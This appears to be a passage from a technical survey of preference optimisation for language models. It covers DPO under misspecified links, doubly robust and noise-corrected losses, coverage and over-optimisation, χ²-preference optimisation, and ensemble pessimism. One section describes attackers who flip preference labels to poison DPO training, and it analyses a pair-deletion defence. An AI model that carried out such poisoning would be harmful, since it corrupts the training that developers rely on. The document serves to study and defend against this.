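Suppose people choose according to differences in reward, but with a Cauchy link function, whose probabilities approach 1 far more slowly than those of the logistic function. They then choose the better response 75% of the time when the reward gap is 1 and about 92% of the time when it is 4. Fitting a logistic model to these rates gives estimated gaps of about 1.1 and 2.5, so the second gap appears to be about 2.25 times the first when it is actually four times as large.

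Assuming the wrong link function usually preserves the order of the responses to a prompt. Under any increasing link, a response with a higher reward has a higher win rate, and DPO's fitted rewards follow the win rates if pairs are independent draws and the policy is unrestricted. But the wrong link distorts how the policy divides its changes among prompts. Take two prompts with reward gaps of 1 and 4, each with two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. At β = 4, the true optimum gives the better response 56% of the time on the first prompt and 73% on the second. A policy learned by assuming a logistic link, with the same average KL divergence from the reference, gives it 60% and 72% of the time, so it changes too much on the prompt with the smaller reward gap. This loses only about 1.5% of the possible gain in reward, but other links cause larger losses.

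Assuming the wrong link can also make preferences look as if no reward explains them. Suppose three responses have rewards 0, 1 and 4. Under a Cauchy link, the second beats the first 75% of the time, the third beats the second 90% of the time, and the third beats the first 92% of the time. If we assume a logistic link instead, the first two rates together imply a reward gap of 3.3 between the best and worst responses, while the third implies a gap of 2.5.

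### Fitting the policy without knowing the link

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, lets the link be any increasing function Φ. The target is the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average KL divergence from the reference policy stays within a fixed budget. It has the same form as the RLHF optimum, with β at whatever value uses up the budget. Write $u_\pi(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for a policy's log-ratio. As in the derivation of DPO, the reward equals $\beta u_{\pi^*}$ plus a constant for each prompt, and the constant cancels within a pair. So

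$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\Phi\big(\beta\,[u_{\pi^*}(x,y_1)-u_{\pi^*}(x,y_2)]\big)=\Psi\big(t_{\pi^*}(x,y_1,y_2)\big),$$

where $t_\pi$ is the difference in log-ratios and $\Psi(z)=\Phi(\beta z)$.

Econometricians call this a *single-index model*. However complicated the prompt and responses are, they affect the choice only through one number, the index $t$. Each candidate policy determines a candidate index. If the policy class contains the optimal policy, one of these indices is the right one, and some increasing function Ψ maps it to the true choice probabilities.

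With an unknown link, comparisons no longer determine the scale of the reward. A 73% win rate fits a gap of 1 under σ(z) and a gap of 2 under σ(z/2). This doesn't affect the policy when the KL budget is fixed. In the South Africa example, the rewards 0, 1 and 2 with β = 1 give a policy with a KL divergence of 0.32. With rewards of 0, 2 and 4, a budget of 0.32 requires β = 2, which gives the same policy. As before, adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change the policy either. In practice, the developer fits the index first and then chooses β on held-out prompts to meet the budget. For a language model, Kallus approximates the rescaled policy by mixing the next-token scores of the trained and reference models.

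This approach also works for the earlier example where everyone agreed on the order but half the people had weak preferences. No Bradley–Terry reward fits their pooled choices, but an average of two logistic curves does, and that average is a valid link as long as the mix of people is the same for every prompt. The approach can't handle cyclic preferences, because no link can represent them.

### When choices identify the policy

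Comparisons determine the index only up to an increasing transformation, but the policy depends on the relative sizes of its values. If the data compared only the responses with rewards 0, 1 and 4, rewards of 0, 1 and 2.5 would fit the same win rates exactly under another link, because both sets put the three pairwise gaps in the same order.

Kallus therefore assumes that indices which fit the choices equally well imply the same policy, and shows when this holds. The index for response 1 against response 3 equals the index for 1 against 2 plus the index for 2 against 3. A transformation $m$ that preserves this relation must satisfy $m(a+b)=m(a)+m(b)$, and an increasing function that does so over a continuous range of values is a straight line through zero. This argument requires a data source that can produce all three pairs among suitable triples of responses, with index values that cover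 such a range. It does not apply if every prompt has only two possible responses.

### Three ways to fit the index

To score a policy, the *profiled* learner computes the index of every recorded pair, finds the nondecreasing curve that makes the recorded choices most likely, and uses that likelihood as the score. To find the curve, it sorts the records by index and averages neighbouring outcomes that are in the wrong order. If the first response lost, won, lost and won in four sorted records, its fitted probabilities of winning are 0, ½, ½ and 1. Kallus proves that the resulting policy converges to the optimal one, but gives no rate. The score also does not vary smoothly with the policy, which makes it hard to optimise.

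The *orthogonalised* learner replaces the best-case curve with an estimate, the share of wins among records with a similar index. It is designed to make the policy insensitive to small errors in this estimate, so they enter the error bound only through squares and products. If the class of indices has fixed complexity, much like a fixed number of parameters, and the true curves are smooth enough, the policy's error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, apart from a logarithmic factor. Because the estimated curve may slope downwards, the learner can't tell an index from its negative, and choosing the negative would produce a policy that seeks low rewards. A separate check that the index correlates positively with recorded wins settles the sign.

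The *ranking* learner needs no curve. It looks for an index that is usually higher in records where the first response won than in records where it lost. This compares one pair with another, whereas ranking accuracy checks only the order within each pair and so reveals little about the size of the gaps. With a class of fixed complexity, the ranking learner's error shrinks at the same rate as the orthogonalised learner's, but with richer classes it can shrink much more slowly. In one case that Kallus works out, the orthogonalised learner's error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ and the ranking learner's like $n^{-1/12}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data for the first and 4,096 times as much for the second.

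Counting correct orderings gives a step-function loss, which gradient methods can't minimise, so Kallus trains a smooth version called pairs-of-pairs DPO. If $s_i$ is the preferred response's log-ratio minus the other response's in record $i$, the loss averages $\log(1+e^{-s_i-s_j})$ over all $i$ and $j$. This reintroduces the logistic function. If the index is unrestricted, the loss is lowest when the index equals the log-odds of the choice, which is also what DPO fits.

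The theorem doesn't cover this version. Kallus suggests extending it with known bounds on such substitute losses, but those bounds compare the loss with that of the best unrestricted index. When the link isn't logistic, the identification condition excludes that index from the class, so the bound doesn't shrink to zero.

### Tests with links that are not logistic

In a simulation, Kallus generated choices from the average of two logistic curves, one shifted left by $s$ and the other shifted right by $s$. At $s=0$ this is an ordinary logistic link. At $s=1.5$ it is nearly flat around zero, so the option with the higher reward is chosen 56% of the time when the reward gap is 1 and 94% of the time when the gap is 2. A logistic fit would estimate these gaps as 0.24 and 2.8. In a two-prompt example like the one above, with these gaps and β = 2, the policy would lose about 7% of the possible gain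 because of these errors.

Each of the 1,000 runs used 1,000 comparisons, ten possible responses per prompt and a small neural network. All the methods did well at $s=0$. As $s$ grew, the average reward fell for both DPO and pairs-of-pairs DPO, although pairs-of-pairs DPO still did well under mild misspecification. The orthogonalised learner did best at every $s$. The profiled learner did less well, but the link barely affected it.

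A second test trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. A reward model served as the true reward, so the test concerns the link function, not agreement with real people. DPO again performed worse as the link moved away from the logistic. This time pairs-of-pairs DPO was the most stable of the new methods, and the other two were noisy. The test had only four runs, and Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively.

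The assumption of one link for all prompts may be hard to meet. Liu and colleagues describe models in which an annotator's reliability multiplies the reward gap, and in some recent ones reliability varies with the type of prompt. If people judge poems less reliably than arithmetic, the link is flatter for poems, and a method with a single link incorrectly attributes this to smaller reward gaps. A weaker assumption is that people choose the better response more than half the time, whatever the prompt. Under that assumption alone, one could learn from the comparisons which response is better but not by how much, except in simple classes of indices.

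### Two models, one of which may be wrong

A flexible link can't correct a reward model that puts responses in the wrong order. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they estimate a treatment's effect. They often combine a model of patients' outcomes with a model of who received the treatment. The combined estimate is *doubly robust*, meaning that it converges to the true effect if either model is right.

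To see how this works for preferences, suppose we want to know how often response C beats a response drawn from the data. Let $m$ be the true win rate and $\hat m$ a preference model's prediction. Let $q$ be the probability that C appears in the data and $\hat q$ the developer's estimate of it. The doubly robust method takes the prediction and adds the errors observed in comparisons that involve C, weighted by $1/\hat q$. With unlimited data, this gives

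$$\hat m+\frac{q}{\hat q}\,(m-\hat m),\qquad\text{with error}\quad\Big(1-\frac{q}{\hat q}\Big)(\hat m-m).$$

The error is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. Suppose $m$ is 0.7, the model predicts 0.5, and C appears with probability 0.2. If the developer knows that probability, the estimate is 0.7. If the developer believes it is 0.4, the correction is half as large as it should be and the estimate is 0.6. If the model had predicted 0.7, any $\hat q$ would have given 0.7.

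Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate in this way how often a policy π beats the responses in the data. Let $z$ be 1 if the first response won and 0 otherwise, let $\hat g$ be the preference model's predicted probability, and let $\hat\pi_{\text{data}}$ be the estimated distribution of responses. Each record contributes

$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y\succ y_a)\big]+\frac12\left[\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\hat\pi_{\text{data}}(y_1)}-\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\hat\pi_{\text{data}}(y_2)}\right]\big(z-\hat g(y_1\succ y_2)\big).$$

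Training maximises the average of this quantity minus the usual KL penalty. Xu and colleagues assume that the reference policy generated all the responses, so the two components that may be wrong in their setup are the preference model and the reference policy. A developer may have to guess the reference policy, for example when a public dataset contains answers from several other models.

If either component is right and β shrinks to zero as the data grow, the trained policy's win rate approaches the best that any policy in the class can reach. This holds whether or not choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If both components are slightly wrong, the bound contains the product of their errors, so errors of 0.1 and 0.2 contribute a term on the order of 0.02. The target still depends on the mix of responses in the data, because it is the same target as in identity preference optimisation.

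When the Bradley–Terry model does hold, Xu and colleagues' bound for RLHF contains the full error in the reward model, and their bound for DPO contains the full error in the reference policy. If both errors are about 0.1, their product is only 0.01. This comparison may be unfair to DPO, which doesn't require knowing where the responses came from. With unlimited data and under its usual assumptions, DPO recovers the reward whatever reference policy the developer chooses.

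In their first experiment, Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on film reviews, using a policy whose true win rate over the reference was 0.681. They made the preference model wrong by replacing its predictions with random numbers between 0 and 1, and the reference policy wrong by using the model as it was before fine-tuning. When both were wrong, the error barely improved beyond 800 comparisons. It was much smaller when either one was right, and close to zero by 1,500 comparisons when both were.

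They then trained policies and had GPT-4o-mini judge the results. On summaries of Reddit posts, the doubly robust method clearly beat both DPO and RLHF. On a dialogue dataset, the version with a Bradley–Terry preference model won 57% of comparisons with RLHF, which used the same reward model. It performed about as well as DPO. A version with a more general preference model did best.

The weights are the method's weak point for long texts because they multiply across tokens. A policy that makes each of 50 tokens 10% more likely than before gives the whole response a weight of about 117. Xu and colleagues cap the weights to keep training stable, but a capped weight is no longer correct, so the estimate again depends on the preference model where the cap applies.

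### Correcting labels with a known error rate

If random errors reverse a fraction ε of the labels, a true preference of $p$ appears in the data as $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)$. With ε = 0.2, the 88% preference for C over A in the South Africa example appears as 73%, and DPO fits a reward gap of 0.99 instead of 2.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, gave an early correction. If $\ell(y_w,y_l)$ is the DPO loss on a record, they replace it with

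$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\ell(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

On average over the label errors, the loss for the true order has weight $[(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2]/(1-2\varepsilon)=1$, and the loss for the reversed order has weight zero. The expected loss is therefore the same as with clean labels. Label smoothing, an older heuristic, adds the second term instead of subtracting it. This limits overfitting but shrinks the fitted gap in the example further, to 0.56.

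The correction makes the estimate noisier. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, up to a constant for each prompt, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The data needed for a given accuracy grow by the square of that factor.

| Share of labels reversed | Error grows by | Data needed grows by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.6 |
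| 20% | 1.67 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 5 | 25 |

For neural networks, the bound also contains a term that does not vanish with more data. The corrected loss can also fall without limit when each pair has one label and the policy is unrestricted. DPO's gradient weight on a pair shrinks as the policy favors the preferred response more strongly, but the correction adds a constant $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to that weight. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the parameters are bounded.

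In the experiments, GPT-2-large learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, 40% of which had reversed labels. DPO scored 0.88, label smoothing 0.83 and the corrected loss 0.99, the same score as training on clean labels. On real dialogue data with an assumed error rate of 10%, Llama-2-7B's win rate rose by 51% over the starting model with the correction and by 46% with DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the error rate ε by cross-validation, since developers rarely know it.

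A more direct correction puts the errors into the predicted probability. If Δ is the preferred response's lead in implicit reward and ε is the label error rate, the loss becomes $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-\Delta)]$. This is the exact negative log-likelihood of the noisy labels. It can't exceed log(1/ε) on any one record, so a single wrong label has limited influence. Chowdhury and colleagues rejected this loss because its average differs from the clean DPO loss, but Weng, He and Zhou (2025) prove in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* that it gives a near-optimal rate. In one of their settings, the error rate is known exactly because a program deliberately reverses some labels to protect people's privacy.

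An unknown error rate is a special case of an unknown link if the rate is the same for every record. The curve $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\sigma(z)$ is increasing, so Kallus's approach can in principle handle an unknown rate, provided reward gaps are bounded.

Error rates that vary from record to record are harder to handle. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss that ignores a record if its estimated error probability is 0.5, and pushes the policy towards the response labelled as rejected if the estimate is higher. The method depends heavily on this estimate. A 60% win rate could come from a true preference of 60% with no errors, or from a true preference of 70% with a quarter of the labels reversed, and it is impossible to tell which from the labels alone.

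### Corruption of unknown form

Under *Huber corruption*, a standard model in robust statistics, each label comes from the true distribution with probability 1 − α and from an arbitrary unknown one with probability α. More data can't remove the resulting bias. If α is 0.1 and the labels split evenly, the true preference could be anywhere from 44% to 56%.

*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the logistic loss with the squared difference between the label and the predicted probability. When a label contradicts a prediction of 99.9%, the logistic loss is 6.9, while the squared loss never exceeds 1. The paper applies this loss to a variant of DPO with a stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy. It gave the first guarantee under such label corruption for general classes of policies, including neural networks. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline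 Alignment* (2025) analyzes RLHF and DPO together, but under linear assumptions that reduce both to logistic regression.

The bound of Zhou and colleagues contained a bias term of order √α. Weng and colleagues prove that the same algorithm has a bias of order α, which no method can improve by more than a constant factor. At α = 0.01, the term falls from 0.1 to 0.01. They also confirm that when labels are both privatized and corrupted, it matters which happens first. The algorithm scales up every label to correct for those reversed for privacy, and this magnifies any corruption that came afterwards. If the program reversed 27% of the labels for privacy, later corruption has about 2.2 times the effect of earlier corruption.

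### Labels that an attacker chose

An attacker who chooses which labels to reverse can do more damage than random errors. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who reverses at most $K$ of $N$ labels. They use the same linear form for the policy as Chowdhury and colleagues. Reversing a pair's label then changes its gradient by β times the difference between the two responses' features, whatever the current parameters. The length of this change is the same whichever response the label favours, so the developer can compute a score for every pair before training without knowing which labels are false.

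Their method deletes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores. If $S_K$ is the sum of those scores and δ is the next highest score, the gradient after an attack differs from the clean DPO gradient by at most

$$\frac{K\delta+S_K}{N}+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}.$$

Under plain DPO, the same attacker can shift the gradient by at most $S_K/N$, which is smaller, so this formula never shows that deleting pairs is better than doing nothing. A tighter version can show this because it uses the actual bias from deleting clean pairs, but calculating that bias requires clean labels. Another variant reduces the weight of high-scoring pairs instead of deleting them.

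The main experiment used 160,000 training pairs from Reddit, fixed text features instead of a full language model, and attacks that reversed 30% of the labels. When the attack hit the highest-scoring pairs, deletion cut the divergence from the clean policy from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the best case for the method, since it deletes exactly the pairs that the attacker changed. Against an attack aimed at a particular policy, deletion improved on regularised DPO by only 9%, from 0.130 to 0.118. With fewer reversed labels, deletion could do more harm than the attack. The guarantee fails if the attacker reverses more than $K$ labels, but setting $K$ high to be safe discards more good data.

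### The assumptions that remain

All of these methods need data that cover the responses a good policy would give. A better link, preference model or label correction adds no information about responses that nobody compared. The methods also need a suitable policy class. Kallus assumes that this class contains the target, as do Chowdhury and colleagues, while the doubly robust method guarantees only the best win rate within the class. The theorems limit the complexity of the class, and most assume that training finds the exact optimum. The deletion method's theorem covers gradient descent instead, but only for linear features.

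Each method also relies on an assumption that ordinary preference data can rarely confirm. Depending on the method, the link function must be the same for every prompt, one of the two models must be right, or the developer must know the error rate or a limit on the number of wrong labels.

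## How much of the response space must the data cover?

A cautious method only needs data that cover the responses a good policy would give. Plain DPO is not cautious, so its guarantees require data that cover every response any candidate policy might give. No preference dataset comes close, because each contains only a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

### One response that nobody compared

We can add a fourth response, D, to the South Africa example. D confidently states that the country has no president, and its reward is −2. The reference policy gives D a probability of 0.01 and keeps A, B and C in their original proportions. If developers draw 50 pairs from this policy, there is a 37% chance that D never appears. In that case, the comparisons determine the ratios between the probabilities of A, B and C but not the probability of D. With β = 1 and many comparisons among A, B and C,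 the last two policies below have exactly the same DPO loss.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.495 | 0.297 | 0.198 | 0.010 | 0.67 |
| RLHF optimum | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.0005 | 1.35 |
| Same loss, D unchecked | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.053 | 0.90 | −1.67 |

The loss neither favours nor penalises the last policy. The final probability of D depends on how training on the other responses changes the shared parameters, as when "Yes" gained probability in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

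*Over-optimisation* is a decline in the quality of a policy's output while its training objective keeps improving. Part of the decline comes from this kind of estimation error, as the policy moves towards responses whose rewards were never tested against the data.

RLHF can make the same mistake, but only if its reward model scores D at about 7.8, far above the true rewards of the other responses. If developers cap the scores at 2, D's probability cannot exceed 2.6%.

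### Covering one policy or all of them

The coverage ratio from the first section measures how far an error on the data can grow under another policy. Let $e(y)$ be the error in a response's estimated reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,|e(y)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)}}\;\sqrt{\sum_y \pi_{\text{data}}(y)\,e(y)^2}.$$

The first factor on the right is the square root of the coverage ratio for π. The *single-policy coverage* $C^*$ is this ratio for one good policy π\*, averaged over prompts, and the *all-policy coverage* $C^{\text{all}}$ is the largest such average over all candidate policies. In the example, $C^*$ is about 1.8, and $C^{\text{all}}$ is 100, the value for the policy that always answers D. If the typical error on the data is 0.1, the average error is at most 0.13 under π\* but could reach 1 under the policy that always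 answers D. A stricter version of each condition limits the density ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{data}}(y)$ for every response separately. That limit is 2.7 for π\* and 100 for all candidates.

A method that picks the policy with the highest estimated reward needs all-policy coverage, because it tends to pick a policy whose reward it has overestimated. *Pessimism* lowers the estimates for poorly covered responses, so that only the error on the good policy matters. The cautious ranking of slot-machine arms in the first section works the same way.

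### The counterexample that separates DPO from RLHF

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) proves that DPO needs the stricter all-policy condition. Its counterexample has three responses, and the data come from the reference policy, which never gives the third. If a policy's implicit rewards for the first two responses are both too low by a small amount $s$, each of the two gets $e^{-s/\beta}$ times its optimal probability, and the remaining $1-e^{-s/\beta}$ goes to the third. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 puts 9.5% of the probability there, and an error of 0.1 puts 63% there. The KL penalty is infinite in both cases. Because the error is the same for both recorded responses, it cancels from the DPO loss, and more comparisons would not reveal it.

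For RLHF, Song and colleagues assume that the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′. The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is then at most 2R′/β, and the data need to cover only policies within that distance. The bounds on the shortfall from the best possible objective are proportional to

$$C_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for DPO}\qquad\text{and}\qquad C_{\text{near}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for RLHF},$$

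where ε is the mean squared error of the rewards on the data, and each $C$ is the largest density ratio among the policies concerned.

This separation is narrower than it looks. It depends on the cap on rewards, because an unbounded reward model would fail on the same counterexample, according to the paper. The penalty is also infinite only if the third response has a reference probability of exactly zero, which language models do not produce. If that probability were one in a million, the penalty for moving 9.5% of the probability there would be only about 0.11 at β = 0.1, so any serious harm would have to come from a low reward. A policy that counts as "near" the reference can also be very different from it. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the divergence is 20, which permits a policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of one in 485 million.

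*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a later review, uses a related toy example to argue that DPO's solutions include all of RLHF's and some others, and it advises against DPO when the data cover the possible answers poorly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* argues that even all-policy coverage is not sufficient, since a limited policy's result also depends on how often each pair was compared. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues, who prove sufficiency only for policies whose implicit rewards are already accurate on the data. A limited policy may be unable to reach that accuracy.

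### When a model can fill the gap

Coverage of individual responses is too strict a requirement if responses share features. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses in which the features of the second lie halfway between those of the other two. If the reward is linear in the features and people's choices imply that response 2 beats response 1 by 4.5, then response 3 must beat response 2 by 4.5 as well, although nobody compared it. (With the reward weights as printed in the paper, response 3 is actually the worst. Swapping them gives the intended example.)

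In a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 shared features, the data contained comparisons among only 50 responses. Both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50, while preferred responses in the data lost probability. Without the shared features, DPO still raised the average probability of unseen responses, but the increases were unrelated to their quality.

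*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO has no mechanism for raising the probability of a good response that the data don't cover. The loss itself has none, but shared features provided one in the simulation.

### χ²-Preference Optimization: a stronger penalty for rare responses

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, trace over-optimisation to the KL penalty, which grows too slowly as a policy moves towards rare responses. Suppose a policy gives a response 10% of the time and the reference policy gives it once in a million. The response adds only about 1.15 to the KL divergence. It adds about 5,000 to the χ²-divergence,

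$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac12\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\Big)^2.$$

If the data came from the reference policy, the coverage ratio of π is exactly $1+2D_{\chi^2}$. Penalising the $\chi^2$-divergence therefore penalises the factor by which reward errors can grow.

The change to DPO takes one line of code. Where DPO has the logarithm of the density ratio $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the new method has $\phi(z)=z+\log z$:

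$$-\log\sigma\Big(\text{clip}\big[\beta\,\phi(z_w)-\beta\,\phi(z_l)\big]\Big).$$

Here $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses, and "clip" keeps the difference between $-2R_{\max}$ and $2R_{\max}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The term $z$ comes from the χ² penalty and $\log z$ from the usual KL penalty. The method keeps both penalties because, with the χ² penalty alone, the policy could give some responses zero probability, which would break the substitution that removes the reward from the loss.

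At the optimum, no response can become more than about $1+R_{\max}/\beta$ times as likely as it was before fine-tuning. Under the KL penalty alone, the limit is about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the two limits are about 11 and 22,026.

In the example with four responses, suppose that the fitted rewards of A, B and C are right but D's is 3 instead of −2. With β = 0.1, the KL-regularised optimum then produces D 99.9% of the time, for an average true reward of −2. The new method's optimum produces C 86% of the time and D 13%, for an average of 1.47. When all the fitted rewards are right, the new method's caution lowers the average reward only slightly, since its optimum produces C 99% of the time.

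For any comparison policy π\*, Huang and colleagues prove that a suitable β limits the shortfall in average reward to the order of

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^*\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies and $V_{\max}$ limits the differences in implicit reward. Only single-policy coverage appears. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry choices, responses drawn from the reference policy, and a policy class that contains the regularised optimum. The suitable β depends on $C^*$, which developers don't know, and a β chosen without it replaces $\sqrt{C^*}$ with $C^*$.

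They also construct a case in which DPO does poorly whatever the value of β. Two candidate rewards differ only on two responses so rare that, with a probability of at least 6%, neither appears among the $n$ comparisons. If training selects the wrong reward, a small β makes the policy follow the error, and a large β keeps it too close to the reference. DPO's shortfall is at least of order $1/\log n$, while the new method's is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million halves $1/\log n$ but divides $1/\sqrt n$ by about 32. The critical responses are made rarer as $n$ grows, so the case doesn't show that DPO keeps failing on one fixed problem. But because DPO and RLHF return the same policy here and the rewards are bounded, it supports a conjecture by Song and colleagues that single-policy coverage isn't enough for RLHF either.

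The experiment compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts:

| β | Epochs | χ²-Preference Optimization | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At their best settings, the methods perform within the margin of error of each other. The new method is much less sensitive to a small β or a long training run. Some of that is expected, because the same β imposes a stronger penalty in the new method.

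### An ensemble that needs no knowledge of the data source

The χ² guarantee fails when other models wrote the responses, as in UltraFeedback, because the penalty then measures distance from the wrong distribution. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, by Barla, Nevali, Viano and Cevher, introduces Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), which instead derives its pessimism from disagreement between the models in an ensemble.

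PEPO splits the comparisons into $L$ separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each, updating only a small set of added parameters. The loss includes a shift that makes each estimated gap more conservative, as if the response in question had lost two further comparisons. To answer a prompt, PEPO gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any member gives it, after a correction for each prompt. Suppose two members give A, B, C and D these probabilities, and ignore the correction:

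| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Member 2 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| PEPO | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

PEPO can sample responses in proportion to their minimum probability across members without summing that minimum over all possible texts, which would be infeasible. It draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that member's own probability. If it rejects the response, it draws again. Here it accepts 56% of draws, and sampling takes longer the more the members disagree.

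The proof has three steps:

1. With enough members, the ensemble's worst-case estimate of how much better each response is than the average response in the data lies below the truth with high probability.
2. Once overestimates are ruled out, the policy's shortfall is at most the square root of $C^*$ times the mean squared estimation error on the data.
3. That error shrinks like $1/N$, because each member is a maximum-likelihood fit to its share of the $N$ comparisons.

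Together they bound the shortfall in the RLHF objective, up to logarithmic factors and powers of $R_{\max}$, by

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*\,e^{R_{\max}}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal Y|^2\log(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal Y|$ are the numbers of prompts and responses. A second bound shrinks like $1/(\beta N)$ but needs the stricter form of single-policy coverage.

The first step, as stated, has a gap. If a response appears in no comparison, the loss has no term that would lower its rating and the shift is zero, so every member could rate it highly and the minimum would stay high. Such responses are the source of the problem, and the theorem seems to need a further rule for them.

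The result also treats every response separately, so it is of little use for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ possible responses of 50 tokens, and the theorem would require about 3,800 members even for a single prompt.

PEPO needed only two or three ensemble members in the experiments, and larger ensembles did worse on two of the models because each member had less data. In training on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply for every model tested, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. Stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss did not select its best checkpoint. At each method's best epoch, PEPO won 76.1% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons when used to train a Llama 8B model and 87.2% when used to train Mistral-7B, while χ²-Preference Optimization won 70.7% and 82.8%. The PEPO figures come from a faster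 version that takes the minimum token by token, which the theorem does not cover.

### Which pairs to compare: margin and connectivity

Coverage concerns single responses, but people judge pairs, and the choice of pairs matters too. Pukdee and colleagues identify two quantities that govern how many comparisons are needed to learn a reward. The *margin* is the true reward gap between two responses. The *connectivity* λ measures how clearly the compared pairs reveal a difference between candidate reward functions:

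$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim Q}\big[f(x,y)-g(x,y)\big]}.$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are two candidates, $\Delta_f$ is the reward gap $f$ gives a pair, and $Q$ is the distribution of responses on which the reward has to work. If two candidates agree on all recorded pairs but differ on $Q$, λ is zero. The mean squared error of the estimated gaps is at most of order $K_n/\lambda$, where $K_n$ depends on the complexity of the class and the number of comparisons.

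For three responses that matter equally and have separate rewards, λ follows directly from the share of comparisons given to each pair:

| Comparisons | λ | Error bound, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| All three pairs equally | 3 | 1 |
| A–B and B–C, half each | 1.5 | 2 |
| 99% A–B, 1% B–C | 0.045 | 67 |
| A–B only | 0 | none |

A learned reward orders a pair correctly whenever its error is smaller than the margin. This leads to a bound on the share of pairs it orders correctly:

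$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;\sup_{k>0}\Big[P(\text{margin}\ge k)-\frac{c\,K_n}{k^2\lambda}\Big],$$

for some constant $c$. If every margin is at least 1 and the mean squared error is 0.1, at least 90% of pairs are in the right order. With margins of only 0.5, the guarantee falls to 60%.

Simulations suggest that the data should mix easy and difficult comparisons. When the rejected responses were nearly all very bad or nearly all very good, both connectivity and accuracy fell. High connectivity did not guarantee accuracy, and choosing rejected responses to increase connectivity helped only when margins were already large.

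On real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beat the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. However, the comparison covers only four datasets, and UltraFeedback was tested on its own kind of data. The practical advice for developers is to measure connectivity against the responses the model will judge. They have less control over margins, which depend on a true reward that nobody observes.

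### Collecting fresh preferences during training

All of these remedies work with a fixed dataset. If annotators can label the policy's new responses during training, their labels will reveal many errors. In the example where D reaches 90%, 18 of the next 100 pairs would compare D with another response, and annotators would almost always reject D.

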